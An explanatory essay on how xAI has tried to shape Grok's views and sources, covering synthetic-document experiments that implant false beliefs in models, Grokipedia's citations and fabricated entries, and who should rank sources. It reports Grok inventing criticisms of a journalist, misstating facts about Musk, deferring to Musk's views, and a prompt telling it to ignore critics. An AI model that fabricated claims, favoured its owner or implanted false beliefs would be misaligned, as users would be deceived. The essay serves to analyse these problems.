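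Four workers told Business Insider that the training methods seemed to heavily prioritize right-wing beliefs, and one described the goal as "the MAGA version of ChatGPT". Another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called the work "very normal". xAI did not respond to a request for comment. The documents are good evidence of what xAI asked its tutors to do, but they don't show how much the ratings changed Grok. Measuring that would require comparing the same model before and after training on the ratings.

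### The plan to rewrite the training text

All developers choose their training text, and some give preferred sources extra weight. Stuff (2025) reports that OpenAI trained GPT-3 on Wikipedia up to six times more than on other datasets because it considered Wikipedia higher quality.

xAI has tried to remove one source entirely. In December 2024, its cofounder Igor Babuschkin wrote that it had been "a struggle" to filter biased ChatGPT responses out of the training data, according to Musk Watch. He called them the main reason why Grok still gave biased answers. xAI could have tested this by training a small model with and without the ChatGPT text, but Babuschkin's statement gave no such result.

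In June 2025, days after accusing Grok of "parroting legacy media" on political violence, Musk announced a plan to have Grok "rewrite the entire corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors", and then to retrain on the result (Axios, *Elon Musk wants to put his thumb on the AI scale*, 2025). He also asked X users to suggest "divisive facts", meaning claims that are "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true".

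Grok 4 came out less than a month later. *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* reports that xAI did not disclose the model's training data or methods at launch. But training Grok 4 took more than ten times as much computing power as training the previous version, so much of that work had probably happened before Musk announced the plan. According to CBS News, it is not known whether xAI used any of the "divisive facts".

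In September 2025, Musk spoke as if the rewriting were already under way. Fortune reported him as saying that Grok looked at a source such as a Wikipedia page and decided "what is true, partially true or false, or missing". Grok would then rewrite the page. According to Telecom Live's *Grok can rewrite Wikipedia to remove falsehoods and add missing context*, he said Grok did the same with books, PDFs and websites. The article presents this as a way of cleaning up Grok's training data.

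The following month, xAI launched Grokipedia, its online encyclopedia. Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete", according to Tuquero (2025). So xAI did rewrite one large body of text, but publishing it as a website doesn't show that xAI trained a model on it. A million encyclopedia articles are also a tiny part of a large model's training data.

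There is no public evidence that xAI carried out the rest of the plan, and its later announcements were about other things. In July 2026, it presented Grok 4.5 as a model for coding and office work, trained with the coding company Cursor, according to PYMNTS's *SpaceX Debuts Expanded Version of Grok AI Model*. The next month, Musk told SpaceX staff that Grok would be trained on the company's internal data, according to Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Tells SpaceX Staff Grok Will Be Trained On Their Work* (2026). xAI's outline of how it trained Grok 4.6 mentions curated text written by models. That text could include rewritten web pages, but it could equally be worked examples in mathematics or programming.

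### Training a false claim into a model

Experiments on open models show what a plan like Musk's could do. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make Llama 3.3 70B treat 24 false claims as true, one at a time. For each claim, they had another model write 40,000 news articles, textbook passages, academic papers and other documents in which the claim was true. They mixed these with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture. Writing the documents cost about $80 per claim.

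The researchers compared this training with a system prompt, using the most convincing of 20 that Claude had written for each false claim. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. Both methods led the model to apply most of the claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven. The results differed when the researchers challenged the model, either by telling it that it had learned something false and should answer from first principles, or by having a second model argue against the claim over four turns. The prompted model often gave the claim up, while the trained model mostly kept it and sometimes tried to persuade its opponent.

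How well the training worked depended heavily on how plausible the claim was. It worked well for invented news, such as a golfer rejecting a move to a rival league, and for technical errors that sound reasonable. It worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to treat gravity as following an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a text.

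General knowledge is not enough to rule out many false claims in political disputes. For example, one false claim used in this line of research is that Kansas voters approved an abortion ban in 2022. They rejected it, but a model can detect the error only if it remembers the result or looks it up. Longer reasoning didn't help much in a separate test on Qwen3-32B, where none of four ways of extending the model's reasoning consistently weakened the false claims.

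#### Names in the training text

Slocum and colleagues also tested whether it mattered who made a claim in the documents. They revised the documents to credit the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones, or to nobody. The model learned the claim about equally well each time. Consistency across the documents and direct statements of the claim mattered much more.

If a model absorbs a claim regardless of who made it, developers have a good reason to reject some sources before training. They can't leave a thousand hoax articles in the training text and rely on the model to discount them. But the models in these experiments were trained on documents that all agreed. A model might give more weight to a source's name if the documents contradicted one another and careful sources were usually right.

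The result also suggests that rewriting training text would be an effective way to change a model. Ordinary text contains several versions of a disputed claim. If Grok rewrote them all to agree, the text would have the consistency that made false claims easiest to teach, whether the agreed version was true or false.

#### Teaching a rule about a source

Musk objects to a class of sources, "legacy media," rather than to a single claim. The closest experiment is Sutradhar and Roger's, because they taught their model to trust anything in one slot of the prompt. They trained it on documents about thousands of false facts, with the relevant fact in the slot each time, and then tested it on facts it had never seen. On simple questions, the original model treated the new fact as its own knowledge 9% of the time. That rose to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000.

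Training can teach a model a general rule about where to get information, which the model applies to new claims. The effect was weaker when a user pushed back. The new facts also came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably made them easier. The experiment taught trust, but a developer could use the same approach to train a model to disregard whatever appears under a newspaper's name.

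#### Detecting it

A developer or an auditor with full access to the model might notice such training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), which used the Kansas claim among others, reports that comparing the model's activations with the original's reveals traces of training on a narrow subject. Slocum and colleagues also found that models sometimes brought up the false claim in answers on distantly related subjects, though mixing ordinary web pages into the training data reduced this.

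### Why Grok still resembles its rivals

Despite this, Grok's answers on many questions don't differ sharply from those of other chatbots. Dolan (2025) describes a study in which Grok assessed controversial claims much as its main competitors did. The philosopher Dan Williams discusses this convergence in his essay "How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion", which Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) dates to March 3, 2026. Hvylya summarizes his argument.

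Williams gives a commercial reason and a technical reason for the convergence. Musk can post falsehoods to admirers on X with little consequence, but a chatbot company is competing for users of every political persuasion, who will leave if its answers are unreliable. Williams also argues that it is "simply very difficult" to build a system that is trustworthy on a vast range of topics while spreading conspiracy theories on some. His main example is the July 2025 update after which Grok praised Hitler. He concedes that the convergence may be temporary.

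The experiments support part of the technical argument, since claims that contradict basic knowledge are hard to train into a model and tend to fail under scrutiny. Changing prompts can also have unpredictable effects. When The New York Times tested xAI's prompt changes, some of Grok's answers moved left. The Times called this a sign of the limits Musk faces, as quoted by FlowingData.

But the same research counts against a broader version of the argument. Slocum and colleagues trained plausible false claims into a model for about $80 each, and the model retained most of them. A developer that wanted Grok to be wrong about a few dozen disputed events could probably do it without producing another "MechaHitler". Commercial pressure would also be weak, since customers won't leave over errors they don't notice, and a company that buys Grok to write code may not care what it says about Kansas.

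Grok's answers about Musk fit this narrower kind of slant. Gizmodo reported that Grok rated him smarter than Einstein and fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. In screenshots from one user, Grok's explanation for the fall of Rome changed considerably when the question attributed a theory to Musk. These are only a few exchanges, and a flattering line in the prompt could explain them as well as training could. Skeptical Science's *Consensus machines* draws the same distinction, describing Grok as reasonable except when asked about its owner.

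xAI's own account of Grok 4 is more telling. The model searched for Musk's opinions "to align itself with the company", as Willison quotes it, and xAI wanted to stop this. Training had apparently given Grok a preference for one person's views that nobody had asked for. That makes Williams's point about how hard models are to control, but here the lack of control moved Grok toward Musk.

A simpler explanation for the convergence is that Grok and its rivals are trained on much of the same web text. If Babuschkin was right, xAI's training text also included ChatGPT's answers. Models with similar training text tend to give similar answers unless a developer works hard to separate them. xAI gave its tutors political guidance and repeatedly changed its prompts, but there is no evidence that it retrained Grok on a thoroughly rewritten corpus. Grok's resemblance to its rivals therefore shows that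 moderate efforts had limited effects, but we don't know what a more determined effort would do.

Outsiders can't tell from Grok's answers whether a view of sources came from a prompt or from training, because either can produce the same sentence. A researcher who discussed the Hitler posts in Engadget's *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* likewise said it was hard to be sure without knowing what was in the training data.

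### The cost in accuracy

Standard tests may not reveal what a developer loses by training against a class of sources. Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 models on one false fact each and gave them three common tests of knowledge, science and arithmetic. Their scores matched the original model's within the margin of error. The researchers then tested whether the models could still tell real things from invented ones. They prompted each model with "Is e real or fictional? It is", where e was a name, and measured the probability that it would continue with "real". The score was the average probability for 24 real names minus the average for 24 fictional ones, so 1 means perfect separation and 0 means none.

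The models trained on a single false fact lost this ability. The model trained to trust the slot in the prompt kept most of it, perhaps because its training also included true facts and ordinary questions. So the damage isn't inevitable, but a developer that checked only the usual benchmarks would miss it. Losing the ability would be serious for a chatbot that people ask whether a quotation or an organization is real.

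If a model learned to give newspapers less weight, the effect would be just as easy to miss. Suppose newspapers and posts on X disagree on 5% of the questions in a test, and the newspapers are right on 70% of those. A model that switches from following newspapers to following posts drops from 70% to 30% on the disputed questions, but its overall score falls by only two percentage points. The developer might accept such a small drop, even though nearly all of it comes from the questions people argue about. If the posts were right more often, the same switch would improve the model, so the developer needs to measure the sources' accuracy on those questions before training rather than assume it from the type of source.

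The loss would also extend to encyclopedias and databases that draw on press reports. A model trained to discount the press but not these works would treat the same figure as reliable in an encyclopedia and unreliable in a news report. To be consistent, the developer would have to train the model to discount these works too, leaving it little to check a post against.

Rewriting the training text also risks passing the rewriting model's mistakes on to the next model. If Grok wrongly "corrects" a death toll in an encyclopedia article, a newspaper report may still give the original figure, and a model trained on both has some chance of getting it right. If Grok makes the same change to the report, the next model will learn only the wrong figure.

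## Grokipedia as a test of different source rules

On October 27, 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, an encyclopedia of 885,279 articles that Grok wrote, often starting from Wikipedia's text. It is the best public evidence of how Grok rewrites a reference work. Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a list of sources whose reliability they have debated, and they discourage citing those they rate unreliable. Grok evidently didn't follow that list, so comparing the two sites shows roughly how an encyclopedia changes without it.

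The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the source rules, because a language model replaced thousands of human writers at the same time as the rules changed, and outsiders don't know what instructions xAI gave the model.

Musk's case for Grokipedia is that Wikipedia inherits the slant of the news outlets it cites. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (Vlahos, Bied and De Bie, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that because Wikipedia treats "legacy media propaganda" as a valid source, it becomes an extension of that propaganda. He has complained in particular about its use of The New York Times and NPR, according to *Elon Musk's 'Grokipedia' cites Wikipedia as a source* (Paoli, 2025). Some research supports the charge of bias. A 2024 report from the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, found that Wikipedia tended to mention prominent left-leaning US politicians with more positive sentiment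 than right-leaning ones. The report called this "suggestive evidence", which is fair, since politicians also differ in what they have done. The finding doesn't show that Wikipedia's choice of sources caused the difference. Other critics blame the narrow range of people who edit Wikipedia and who write the works it cites.

### How Grok writes and edits the articles

Musk said his team had Grok research the rest of the internet as it rewrote Wikipedia's articles. To see how much it changed, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025), in *What did Elon change?*, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles in the three days after the launch and matched them with Wikipedia's. (Triedman works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which is connected to Wikipedia, but they released their data for others to check.)

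The researchers cut each article into overlapping chunks of about 250 tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads, and used a model to turn each chunk into a list of numbers representing its meaning. The similarity of two chunks is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point the same way. About 56% of the Grokipedia articles carried a notice that they were adapted from Wikipedia, and their average similarity to the matching Wikipedia articles was 0.90. The rest averaged 0.77, though some of them were also copies. The article on an Indian power station had no notice but repeated Wikipedia's wording exactly, including the error "Commissioned on 1996".

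A similarity of 0.90 doesn't mean that 90% of the words are the same. Triedman and Mantzarlis point out that the score can also miss a single changed word that alters how an event reads.

Grok stayed closest to Wikipedia in articles on science, technology and sport. It rewrote articles on politics, history and biography much more, along with those that Wikipedia rates highest in quality. Of 2,056 articles on subjects that Wikipedia lists as controversial, 93% had no adaptation notice.

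Readers can't edit Grokipedia directly. They highlight a passage, propose a change and give sources, and Grok approves or rejects it. At first, the median decision took about three minutes. Grok also proposes changes itself. CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026) reports that by early that year Grok was making more than three-quarters of the suggestions, and that it accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people. A day after the US government released a batch of files on Jeffrey Epstein, Grok suggested adding to Musk's entry that the files had never mentioned him, when in fact they had mentioned him several times. The rejections suggest that Grok does some checking of its own proposals, but it is likely to miss any mistake that it makes both as author and as reviewer.

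Grokipedia then stopped reviewing suggested edits. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn't Tell Anyone*, examined 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision after late April 2026. As a test, they submitted the news that SpaceX, xAI's parent company, had gone public in June. That suggestion stayed "in review" along with about 13,000 others. They also found that a mass rewrite on March 14 had changed the log, so that many edits once marked as accepted now appeared as rejected, even where the article still contained them. The log could therefore mislead outsiders about what evidence Grok accepts.

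By August the site had over 6 million articles. It began updating again in late September, according to *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* (Adair, 2026).

### What Grok cites

Grokipedia's articles are longer than Wikipedia's and cite about twice as many sources. Triedman and Mantzarlis sorted those sources using Wikipedia's own list and, separately, scores from 0 to 1 that combine several expert ratings of news sites.

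| Measure | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to sources Wikipedia rates "generally reliable" | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to "blacklisted" sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Citations to sites with an expert score of 0.6 or more | 27.4% | 21.3% |
| Articles citing at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles without an adaptation notice | 0.9% | 11.7% |

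The last two rows make the change look bigger than it is, because a longer list of citations has more chances to include a bad one. Suppose one citation in 1,000 goes to a blacklisted site. An article with 20 citations then has a 2.0% chance of containing at least one such citation, and an article with 40 has a 3.9% chance, even if both authors are equally careful. The shares of citations aren't inflated by longer lists, and they also got worse.

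Wikipedia's low figure for blacklisted sources reflects editors' judgment, but also partly reflects software that blocks most new links to those sites, often because somebody spammed them. Scoring both encyclopedias by Wikipedia's list also favors Wikipedia. The expert scores are more independent, and they also favor Wikipedia, but by a smaller margin.

Triedman and Mantzarlis caution that such lists are highly incomplete and "not objective final judgments on source quality". Wikipedia's list covers only 880 sites, and most citations on either encyclopedia go to sites that neither measure covers. These figures therefore don't show whether Grokipedia's sources in that unrated majority are better or worse than Wikipedia's.

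Grokipedia very rarely cited the most notorious sources. It cited the neo-Nazi forum Stormfront 42 times and the conspiracy site InfoWars 34 times, while Wikipedia cited neither. Grokipedia had roughly 40 million citations, so Stormfront accounts for about one in a million. Whether a citation is a problem depends on how Grok uses it. An article about Stormfront might need to quote the forum, but in an article on the "Clinton body count", a conspiracy theory that Bill and Hillary Clinton have had people killed, Grok cited InfoWars for the idea that the deaths form a pattern, without telling readers how unreliable the site is.

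Among the 100 sites that Wikipedia cites most, 40 are mainstream news outlets and two are academic sources. Grokipedia's top 100 has 29 news outlets and 19 academic sources, which is partly what somebody who distrusts newspapers and wants primary evidence should hope for. But social networks and other sites where anyone can post make up about twice as large a share of Grokipedia's citations as of Wikipedia's. The New York Times, The Guardian and the BBC are still among Grokipedia's most-cited sites. So xAI let in sources that Wikipedia keeps out, and doesn't seem to have replaced Wikipedia's list with a stricter one of its own.

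Some of those sources are people's conversations with Grok on X. Triedman and Mantzarlis found 1,050 links to them. Grokipedia's article on Guy Verhofstadt, a former Belgian prime minister, cites one for a sentence about his handling of a food contamination scandal. That conversation began when a user asked Grok to "dig up some dirt" on him. Grok ended its answer by describing the dirt as "some solid, some speculative", but readers of the article see only a numbered footnote.

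Grokipedia's articles on controversial subjects had the weakest sourcing, with 85.5% citing a generally unreliable source and 21.7% a blacklisted one. In *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities*, DiResta quotes a figure of 2.0% for blacklisted sources in Wikipedia's versions. She adds that Grokipedia's coverage of vaccines and autism gives prominence to researchers whose papers were retracted, which presents a debunked claim as a contested one.

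### Four models as judges

In July 2026, Vlahos and colleagues tried to measure whether articles treat their subjects fairly, which source counts can't show. They used the Wikipedia and Grokipedia articles about 1,394 people who had served in governments around the world between 2016 and 2023. They gave the articles, one at a time, to Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.5. Each model rated each article from −2 (strongly biased against the person) to +2 (strongly biased in favor), with 0 for neutral.

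| Judge | Wikipedia articles rated neutral | Grokipedia articles rated neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 34.7% | 15.2% |
| Grok | 70.0% | 65.6% |
| Mistral | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek | 89.7% | 84.2% |
| Average | 70.3% | 61.0% |

On average, the judges rated 39% of Grokipedia's articles as biased, compared with 29.7% of Wikipedia's. Claude's ratings account for more than half of the gap between those averages. Without them, the gap falls from 9.2 percentage points to 5.8. But every judge, including Grok, rated Grokipedia less neutral than Wikipedia.

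The researchers then asked which politicians each site favors. They used scores that human experts had given political parties on nine dimensions, such as economic policy and support for gay rights, and assigned each politician the party's scores. Letting the models judge ideology as well would have been circular. For each politician and judge they calculated

ΔY = (Wikipedia rating) − (Grokipedia rating)

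and estimated how ΔY changes with each score. Subtracting is a good idea because it removes some of the judge's own bias. If a model rates every article about a right-wing minister one point too low, both ratings fall by one and ΔY stays the same.

ΔY was about 0.23 points lower for politicians whose party was one standard deviation further right on economics, meaning that Grokipedia portrayed them more favorably relative to Wikipedia. Nearly all of that difference came from Grokipedia. For support for gay rights, ΔY rose by 0.17 points, as Wikipedia portrayed politicians from more supportive parties somewhat more favorably and Grokipedia portrayed them somewhat less favorably. Both effects are modest on a scale with a range of four points. Vlahos and colleagues report that ideology explains 22% of the variation in Grokipedia's ratings and 6% in Wikipedia's, but those figures include differences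 in how strict the four judges are, so ideology's own share must be smaller.

Ratings from a panel like this can show that the two sites describe the same people differently, in a direction that models from four companies all detect, but not that Wikipedia is neutral or how biased Grokipedia is in absolute terms. Claude rated a quarter of all the articles neutral and DeepSeek 87%, so the amount of bias found depends mostly on which model rates them. All four models gave the same rating to only 24% of the articles. Nobody compared the ratings with those of human readers.

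The judges may also share a bias. Their prompt defined neutrality using Wikipedia's policy. When the researchers removed the definition and had each model rate 200 articles again, 86% of the ratings stayed the same, so the definition had little effect. But developers train models on a lot of Wikipedia, and the models could have learned to treat its tone as neutral. Subtracting one site's rating from the other's wouldn't remove that bias, because it affects only one of the two sites. Length is another possible cause of the difference in ratings. Grokipedia's articles in the sample averaged about 6,500 words, and the analysis didn't adjust for length, even though a longer article has more room for a loaded sentence.

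Vlahos and colleagues argue that because Grok rated its own encyclopedia less neutral, the patterns must come from the articles, not the judges. Grok's rating addresses the suspicion that rival companies' models marked Grokipedia down. But it is weaker evidence than Vlahos and colleagues suggest, since Grok was probably trained on much of the same text as its rivals, and its ratings showed the smallest difference among the four judges.

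Neutral wording doesn't make an article accurate. An article that omits a minister's fraud conviction may sound more balanced than one that correctly reports it. An evaluator that reads only the article can't tell that the conviction is missing.

The researchers collected the articles on March 26, less than two weeks after the mass rewrite and a month before the updates stopped. The text they judged was therefore close to what readers saw until the end of September.

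### Errors that a source list wouldn't catch

Some of Grokipedia's errors come from trusting a bad source. DiResta's own entry originally repeated a political activist's false claim that her team at Stanford had censored 22 million tweets during the 2020 election. Wikipedia's list could have prevented that error. It would not have prevented many of the others, where Grokipedia cited a respectable source that didn't contain the claim.

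In the entry on the Canadian singer Feist, Tuquero, a PolitiFact reporter, found a line that wasn't in Wikipedia, stating that her father had died in May 2021. The citation led to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that the magazine Vice had published in 2017. Whatever the truth about his death, an article from 2017 can't support it. Elsewhere Grok dropped evidence that already existed. Its article on the word "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's but had none of the 22 references. (PolitiFact made a mistake of its own in this story. It accused Grokipedia of an error about the Nobel Prize ceremony, then withdrew the accusation because Grokipedia had been right.)

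Charlie Savage, a New York Times reporter who covers national security law, found that his Grokipedia entry described events that had never happened. In *Grokipedia's Politicized Hallucinations (About Me)*, he writes that his basic biography was accurate and more detailed than Wikipedia's, but the section on controversies was largely fiction. According to the entry, a National Review writer had accused him in August 2020 of quoting selectively from the plea agreement of Kevin Clinesmith, a former FBI lawyer. Neither Savage's supposed article nor the reply existed. Savage had actually criticized the National Review writer, who admitted the main error, and Grokipedia's footnote linked to that admission. The entry also stated that the Washington Examiner had demanded a retraction from Savage, when he had demanded one from the Examiner.

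Savage concludes that Grok is required to include conservative criticism and makes some up when it can't find any. That would explain why the stories all had the same slant. But he infers the requirement from his own entry, and an instruction to write a "controversies" section for everyone could produce much the same result.

Getting the entry corrected was harder than it should have been. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes how a volunteer showed Grok Savage's blog post and asked it to fix the errors. Grok refused, partly because the request was vague and partly because the post came from the subject of the article and therefore "lacks independent verification". This matches Musk's principle of doubting what a source says about itself. The principle is sensible in general, but an independent source is unlikely to report that an article doesn't exist.

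The volunteer tried again with a narrower request and a Justice Department press release showing that the plea agreement dated from August 19, after the articles that supposedly discussed it. Grok deleted the claim. This time it called Savage's post reliable because "it originates from the subject of the article", the same reason it had given earlier for treating the post as unreliable. Savage eventually got Grok to fix or remove most of the rest.

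Grok held the correction to a stricter standard than the original claim. It would have done better to look for the two articles it had described and delete the paragraph when it couldn't find them. That check doesn't require agreement on which newspapers are reliable.

These errors have persisted. In November 2026, Adair, who founded PolitiFact, found 32 errors in the entry about himself, which was labeled "fact-checked by Grok". He classed only seven as details Grok had made up. A second entry merged him with a baseball player of the same name. He still thinks Wikipedia could learn from the site, because Grok is good at finding facts in obscure online sources, and because his short Wikipedia biography has no errors but also no criticism of his work.

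### From Grokipedia to other chatbots

Grokipedia can reach people who never visit it, because other companies' chatbots use it as a source. In January 2026 The Guardian reported that ChatGPT was doing so, and The Verge then found the same in Google's Gemini and AI search features, Perplexity and Microsoft's assistant. beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn't the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk's Grokipedia* quotes The Verge's figures, which came from the search marketing firm Ahrefs. Grokipedia appeared in more than 263,000 ChatGPT answers to 13.6 million test prompts, or about 2%. Claude reportedly cited it too, but the published figures don't include Claude.

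By March, Ahrefs had counted about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with about 25 million of Wikipedia. Ahrefs' *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia* (2026) puts the ratio at 70 to 1.

Those counts may already have been out of date. Search Engine Roundtable's *Grokipedia Seeing Decline In Google Search Visibility* (2026) reported in February that the site was losing visibility in both Google and ChatGPT after a peak in January. Stan Ventures (2026), another search marketing firm, found that citations in Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, peaked on January 10, the same week Grokipedia's pages ranked highest in ordinary search. The citations then fell along with the site's Google rankings. The firm sells search services and its figures are weak evidence, but the pattern makes sense because a chatbot can only cite what its search tool returns.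 The latest figures are from April, before Grokipedia stopped and resumed updating, so nobody knows how often chatbots cite it now.

This kind of retrieval lets one developer's choice of sources affect another developer's answers. If OpenAI's search tool excluded InfoWars, ChatGPT could still retrieve Grokipedia's article on the Clintons and repeat the InfoWars claims in it. OpenAI told The Verge that ChatGPT's citations let users "assess the reliability of sources directly". But the citation would link only to Grokipedia, and a user would have to open the article and then its footnotes to trace the claims to InfoWars.

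Copying can also make one source look like two. A search might return both Wikipedia's article on the Indian power station and Grokipedia's copy of it. Schuster and colleagues found that models respond strongly to repeated text, so a mistake in Wikipedia could become more convincing to a chatbot because Grok copied it. Grokipedia's pages can also enter other developers' training text, where the damage may be harder to undo, since the models that Slocum and colleagues trained absorbed claims about equally well no matter whom the documents credited.

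A developer can block the direct route by excluding grokipedia.com from search, as xAI does in its example for programmers. This is exclusion by identity. The chatbot loses little where Grokipedia repeats Wikipedia, because Wikipedia is still available, but it loses more where only Grok found the details. For those details, the chatbot could follow Grokipedia's footnote and use the original source if it supports the claim. In Savage's case, the footnote would have led it to an article that told the story the other way around.

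## Who should decide which sources count as reliable

A developer that blocks Grokipedia has ranked it below every site that the search can still reach. Somebody makes decisions like this for every chatbot that searches the web, usually without telling users. The argument for making these decisions openly is that a system that answers from sources has to rank them, no ranking is neutral on every dispute, and whoever does the ranking influences what the chatbot asserts. On this view, the ranking should be open to inspection and challenge.

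### Testing the argument

A chatbot can't report what every source says instead of ranking them, because a search on a disputed claim can match thousands of pages and the model reads only a few. The search results may also be ranked already, as when X's keyword search puts "Top" posts first. A chatbot can ignore who published a claim and judge only the evidence when it can check that evidence itself, as with a sum or a proof that a computer can verify. But it can't count murders on South African farms. It has only the reports of the police, AfriForum and others, and has to decide how much weight to give each.

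The second premise looks weaker, because a developer could rank outlets by how often they turn out to be right. But the ranking would depend on which stories the developer counts. In an invented example, outlet A is right in 95% of its health stories and 80% of its crime stories, and outlet B in 85% and 90%. If 60% of the stories in the test are about health, A ranks first, by 89% to 87%. If 40% are, B ranks first, by 88% to 86%. Separate rankings for health and crime would help, but somebody would still have to decide whether a story about vaccine mandates belongs under health or politics. Not every ranking is arbitrary, though. An outlet that is right half the time on both subjects comes last under any mix of these stories, so a ranking that puts it first is bad.

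There is a good deal of evidence against the third premise. Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models barely distinguish careful outlets from careless ones. When one outlet is missing, models can often get the same facts elsewhere, as Claude did when the BBC was missing. A ranking matters more when there are few sources. Models given only PolitiFact's verdicts mostly repeated them, and people tend to move toward a chatbot's verdict even when it is wrong. So whoever ranks the sources has a lot of influence over what a chatbot says about last night's rumor, but little over what it says about widely reported facts such as the capital of Germany.

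The usual objection to publishing a ranking is that propagandists can game it. If sites score higher for naming their editors, a fake newspaper can invent some. But NewsGuard's *News Reliability Ratings* presents public criteria as an advantage, since any publisher can see how to earn a high score. Both points are right, for different criteria. Editors are easy to invent, but a publisher can only satisfy a rule about correcting errors by correcting them. A developer could also keep its methods for detecting spam secret and still publish which established outlets it excludes, and why.

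Newspapers don't publish rankings of their sources either, and few people think they should. But a newspaper story usually names its sources, while most of Grok's answers on X don't. A reader who distrusts a newspaper can also switch to another, but switching chatbots may help less because developers train them on much of the same text.

The argument therefore holds for disputed claims that a chatbot can't check for itself. It doesn't settle who should rank the sources, and there are at least five candidates.

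### Developers

Developers already decide which sources count as reliable. They can remove a bad source within hours, only they can see everything their search tools return, and they lose customers if their chatbots are often wrong. The largest developers have also published some rules.

OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* introduced the October 2026 version of the Model Spec, the company's public description of how it wants its models to behave. One of the spec's five values is honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains that this means being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model can follow that rule and still rely on an unreliable source.

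The previous year's version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) covered sources in more detail. It told models to describe significant views fairly, particularly those that reliable sources support, but it didn't define "reliable". This wording is probably still a fair guide to OpenAI's approach. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. He complained that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

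Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, comes closer to separating contested claims from debunked ones. Under it, Claude should be balanced where reasonable, informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if some people won't like it. Claude should also be skeptical of low-quality websites, though Anthropic doesn't list any.

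OpenAI's first Spec drew criticism on this point. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one reader said that institutions are "vaguely both sidesist" when they don't want to look biased. The reader wanted OpenAI to make its models more aware of the difference between facts and values. That would help more with a post about slavery and pride than with the USAID death toll, where people disagree about the facts.

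| | Disputed questions | Which sources to trust | The developer's own interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Model Spec (2025) | Describe significant views fairly | "Reliable" ones, not defined | Don't steer users toward an agenda |
| Anthropic, constitution (January 2026) | Balance where informed people disagree, plain statements where evidence is clear | Be skeptical of low-quality sites, not listed | Give Anthropic's interests no special weight when informing people |
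| xAI, prompts (July 2025) | Find sources for all parties | Assume subjective views from the media are biased | Don't rely on the stated beliefs of Musk or xAI |

Only xAI singled out a kind of source by name, and it seems to have dropped that line from its prompts by February 2026. Grok receives its prompt before every answer, whereas the other two documents describe what their developers hope to achieve through training and other means.

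The biggest problem with having a developer judge sources is that some sources report on the developer. One of the three goals OpenAI listed for its 2025 Spec was to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". Any company would want that, but an accurate newspaper report of a lawsuit against OpenAI harms its reputation, so the company has a motive to rank the newspaper lower, even if it never acts on that motive.

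The public also has little control over these rules. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) refers to AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape". Yet Mowshowitz notes that the Spec is the only source of root-level instructions, which neither users nor businesses building on OpenAI's models can override. OpenAI writes the Spec, so outsiders can read and criticize these rules but can't vote on them.

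The worst failure on record is xAI's February 2025 instruction to its chatbot to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. xAI said one employee, acting alone, added the instruction.

### Professional raters and researchers

Several organizations rate news sites, commercially or for research, and a developer could adopt their ratings instead of making its own. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) compared six sets of expert ratings in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* and found that experts generally agree on which news sites are better than others, so the result may not depend much on which rater the developer chooses.

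They then combined the ratings into one score from 0 to 1 for each of 11,520 sites. No rater had covered every site, so the researchers first filled the gaps with estimates based on the existing ratings (imputation). They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of ratings that captures the most variation between sites. A single rater can do little to raise or lower the score of a site that the others have also rated, but if only one of them rated a site, its score depends heavily on that rater.

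Critics of such ratings say that the raters share an outlook. Most are journalists, academics or people who work closely with them, and they may all mistake the habits of their own profession for accuracy. Agreement among raters doesn't rule this out. Suppose each rating is the sum of three independent parts: the site's real accuracy, an outlook that all the raters share, and the rater's own error. Suppose also that, across sites, accuracy and outlook each have a variance of 1 and the error has a variance of 0.5. Any two raters' scores then have a strong correlation of (1 + 1)/2.5, or 0.8, but one rater's scores correlate with real accuracy at only 0.63. Averaging six raters raises this to 0.69, and no number of raters could raise it above 0.71, because averaging reduces their separate errors but not the effect of their shared outlook.

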